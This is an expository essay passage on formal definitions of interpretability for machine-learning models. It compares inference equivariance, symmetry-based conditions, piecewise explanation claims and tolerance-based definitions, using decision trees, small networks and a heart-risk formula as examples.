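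Direct tests work when people know what to test for. Lipton recalls a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using it to decide who needed urgent care would have been dangerous. A doctor who can read the model may notice such a rule even if nobody thought to test for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise trace the need for interpretability to requirements that people cannot fully write down in advance. But people can still miss errors in a model they can read. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants were worse at catching large mistakes when they could see how the model worked.

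### Reaching the same answer as the model

The most direct way to formalise a reader's ability is to require that the reader and the model agree. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call this *inference equivariance*. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning and τ a translation from the model's symbols into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if

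for every input x: h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

In other words, translating the input and reasoning about it oneself gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output. In their example, the model has two unexplained inputs and one output. The user translates the first input as "is a one", the second as "is red" and the output as "is even":

| X₁ (one) | X₂ (red) | Model's output | User's reasoning |
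|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | a red zero is even |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | a zero of another colour is even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a one is not even |

The two routes agree in every row, but the table covers only three of the four combinations of the two yes-or-no features, leaving out the red one. If the model classified a red case as even, the user would be wrong about it, and the error would not show up in the three rows.

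Every function meets this definition for some user and some translation. We can leave the symbols unchanged and choose a user whose reasoning exactly copies the model. A secret neural network is then perfectly interpretable to anyone who has memorised all its answers, or to a second computer running the same network. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, though not to every user. The formula also permits a useless translation that turns both "approve" and "refuse" into "decided", so that a user who always answers "decided" is always right. Barbiero and colleagues later require that a translation preserve meaning, which excludes this case.

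Checking the definition directly takes exponentially many comparisons. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. If the user's reasoning were written as a decision tree, a program could compare it with the model's tree in polynomial time, as in the test for predictive equivalence. But nobody can write down exactly how a person would answer every case.

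Barbiero and colleagues reduce the number of cases to check by replacing the raw input with a few concepts that contain everything relevant to the answer. If "one" and "red" are enough, there are four cases instead of 10³⁰. Someone still has to establish, however, that the program recognises ones and red objects correctly in all those pictures. The paper also treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model can be partly interpretable if the user and the model agree on only some inputs.

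### Adding conditions on meaning and thought

Predicting a model's answers is not the same as understanding it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call the ability to predict essential but not enough. A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same, as a quarter turn leaves a square looking the same. They keep inference equivariance and add three more conditions:

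- One can reduce the input to fewer facts without losing anything relevant to the answer.
- The model's variables mean what the user takes their names to mean.
- The model belongs to a family of functions that the user can reason about.

To illustrate the last condition, they describe a model that predicts 1 when exactly one of two features is present, as with the staircase light. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent this model. If either feature alone raises the total above the threshold for predicting 1, both together raise it further, but the model predicts 0 when both are present. A researcher who can also imagine a correction for that case can represent the model, so it is interpretable only to the researcher.

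A decision tree computes the function in this example with three tests, and the student could surely follow it. Whether the model is interpretable to the student therefore depends on which functions we assume the student can think in. A weakness of the definition is that it takes these functions as given and provides no way to discover them.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define interpretability for an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary and limited computing power. The model's concepts must mean what the user means by them, so enlarging an apple must raise its score for size. The model's output may depend only on those shared concepts, so rotating the apple must not change the output if it changes none of the concepts. The model may combine the concepts only in ways the user can manage, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

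They conclude that, for interpretability as they define it for this user, the trade-off with accuracy is an artefact of how people design models. They acknowledge that other premises would lead to other theories, much as changing Euclid's postulates leads to other geometries.

### Explaining a model piece by piece

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, offer a test that a regulator could apply. They draw the model as a graph of operations, divide it into parts and attach to each part a claim about what it does, with evidence. For instance, they might claim that one part gives a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, and support this with a short calculation. Further claims explain how the parts combine. If the claims cover every part and every combination, the model is inherently explainable. A model that fails the test may still be explainable.

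Decision trees meet the definition because each path comes with the claim that its conditions lead to its prediction, and a further claim says how the paths combine: exactly one of them matches any input. A linear regression with 10,000 features also has formally valid claims, since each feature contributes its weight and the contributions add up. But Merry and colleagues think this description explains almost nothing unless someone can sort the features into meaningful groups. The same objection applies to a tree with a billion leaves, because "exactly one of these billion paths applies" explains no more, although Merry and colleagues do not draw that conclusion in their discussion of trees.

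The test also allows superfluous conditions. "No past default, no steady income and a guarantor lead to approval" is a true claim about a path through the loan tree, and the path proves it. A reader can pass the test with this claim without discovering that the guarantor was enough.

Merry and colleagues argue that densely connected neural networks are not interpretable because there are too many ways to divide them. Even a network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections to consider. A tree with 336 branches has just as many subsets, so the count alone is weak evidence. Their better argument is that a tree's paths show where to divide it, while a dense network has no similar guide.

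They demonstrate the method on PREDICT, a formula for the risk of heart disease and stroke that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The formula has 12 predictors, and their explanation of it contains 17 claims, including that each extra year of age raises the risk by 7 to 8 per cent. They wrote the explanation for academics who know predictive models, so a patient would need a different version. In each case, the audience decides whether the language is understandable and the evidence is good enough. The criterion gives regulators a procedure, but two audiences can follow it and reach different verdicts.

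### A definition with adjustable tolerances

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define inherent interpretability for the language models that their company, Guide Labs, builds. Such a model gives each possible next word a score. Their definition covers particular explanations of that score, such as how much each concept contributed to it, and has five conditions:

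- The model actually uses the concepts to compute the score.
- The explanation predicts how the score changes when someone alters a concept, to within a tolerance ξ.
- Training has prepared the model for such alterations.
- The concepts' descriptions are accurate.
- The concepts account for at least a share ζ of the prediction.

Suppose the score for "goal" is 5, of which the concept of football contributes 3, other concepts contribute 1.5 and 0.5 is unexplained. The concepts then account for 90 per cent of the score. If removing football lowers the score by 2.9 instead of 3, the explanation is accurate enough for a tolerance of 0.2 but not for 0.05. So whether the model meets the definition depends on the tolerance and on the share of the score that the concepts must explain, and someone has to choose both.

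Madsen and colleagues claim only that a model which meets their definition gives reliable answers to specified questions, not that it is understandable as a whole. The condition on descriptions also shows how an explanation can mislead even when its numbers are correct. If a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender, the explanation may correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but its label leaves out the gender information that is removed too.

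### Four difficult cases

Four models show how these definitions differ: a tree with 30 levels and familiar features, the rule "yes if any of a hundred features is present", the network for the staircase light, and a tree three tests deep that uses unnamed numeric features in tests such as "feature 13 is at most 0.4".

| Model | Can a person work out one answer? | Take in the whole model? | Say what each part means? | Most features an AXp can need |
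|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-level tree | yes | no | yes | 30 |
| Rule with 100 features | yes | yes | yes | 100 |
| Tiny neural network | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Short tree, unnamed features | yes | yes | no | 3 |

All four pass if the reader only has to work out one answer while looking at the model, so this ability cannot distinguish the models people find clear from those they don't.

The 30-level tree is perfectly interpretable to an ideal reader under inference equivariance, because following the right branches always gives the right answer. Real readers make mistakes, and one who misreads one test in a hundred would complete a 30-test path without a mistake only 74 per cent of the time. That reader would also have no practical way to answer general questions, such as whether the lender ever refuses a person with a guarantor.

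The rule with a hundred features does worst on explanation length but well on every standard in the table that refers to a reader. The reader-based definitions seem more accurate here, since anyone can understand the rule.

Whether the short tree is interpretable depends on whether its features need to mean anything. Lipton's decomposability excludes the tree, as do the 2026 definitions that require shared concepts. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, would call it interpretable but not explainable. They use "interpretable" for understanding a model's structure and "explainable" for connecting it with knowledge of the subject, and they leave open whether these are good definitions. The distinction fits the tree that imitated a Ms. Pac-Man player, because people could follow that tree without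 learning anything about the game. Similarly, an applicant who hears that feature 13 was too high can follow the rule without learning what the feature means.

### Why a rigorous definition is hard to reach

The same model can be clear to one reader and obscure to another, and the same reader may answer one question about it but not the next. A definition can allow for both by naming the reader and the question. It is harder to allow for the reader's vocabulary. Suppose a lender uses "strong applicant" to mean anyone who has a guarantor, or who has a steady income and no past default. Its whole policy is then a rule with one condition, "approve strong applicants". Anyone can shorten any model this way by inventing a word for whatever it computes. The word helps staff who already use it, but everyone else has to learn its definition. Nobody can tell from the model alone which words its readers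 already understand.

A program's answers can also match a user's when its labels mean something different. In another example from Barbiero and colleagues, a program labels a zero "one" and a one "zero", and treats "one" as even. It gets the parity of every digit right, so a user who checked only its final answers would never discover the swap.

Every definition also needs a limit. Lipton's range of a few orders of magnitude could run from a tree with ten leaves to one with ten thousand, which covers most of the trees people disagree about. Merry and colleagues leave the limit to the audience, and Madsen and colleagues leave it to whoever chooses ξ and ζ. An arbitrary limit can still be useful, as a speed limit is, even though driving doesn't become dangerous exactly at that speed. But traffic engineers can study accidents at different speeds, while experiments on readers have not yet shown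 how understanding declines as trees or explanations grow.

The main difficulty is that a mathematical proof cannot establish what a person will understand. Even when a program proves that two features are enough for a prediction, a reader may draw the wrong conclusion from them. Barbiero and colleagues represent the reader as a function h, but real people forget, guess and give different answers on different days. Experiments can measure what people do, but only for the people and cases tested. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a reader who correctly predicts the model's answer in 40 random cases could still be wrong on up to about 7 per cent of all inputs. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 correct answers in a row.

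### Whether a universal definition is possible

Kevin Murphy says in his 2023 machine learning textbook that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues quote him and reply, in their 2026 paper on symmetries, that the lack of a formal foundation has left the field fragmented. They argue that a definition can include the user and still be mathematical and universal.

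The two positions are compatible if they use "universal" in different senses. No definition can sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones for everyone, because people differ in what they can follow. The textbook is right in that sense, and more mathematics won't change it. But a formula can apply to everyone if it takes the reader, the question and the permitted error as inputs, much as a formula for a safe dose can take the patient's weight. Inference equivariance already has this form. Someone must specify these inputs before the formula can classify a model, and specifying the reader requires evidence about people.

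The prediction that interpretability will never have a definition goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has proved that a more useful one is impossible. But the proposals so far give little reason to expect a definition that everybody will accept. Barbiero and colleagues described their 2025 definition as not universal, and their later theory allows different premises for each kind of user.

People can still make exact claims about particular models. A lender might claim that its loan officers can read a decision tree and correctly predict the tree's decision for a new applicant within a minute at least 95 times out of 100. Anyone can test that claim without settling what interpretability is. Even if the claim is true, the same officers might still be unable to tell an applicant which conditions on her path were necessary for the decision.
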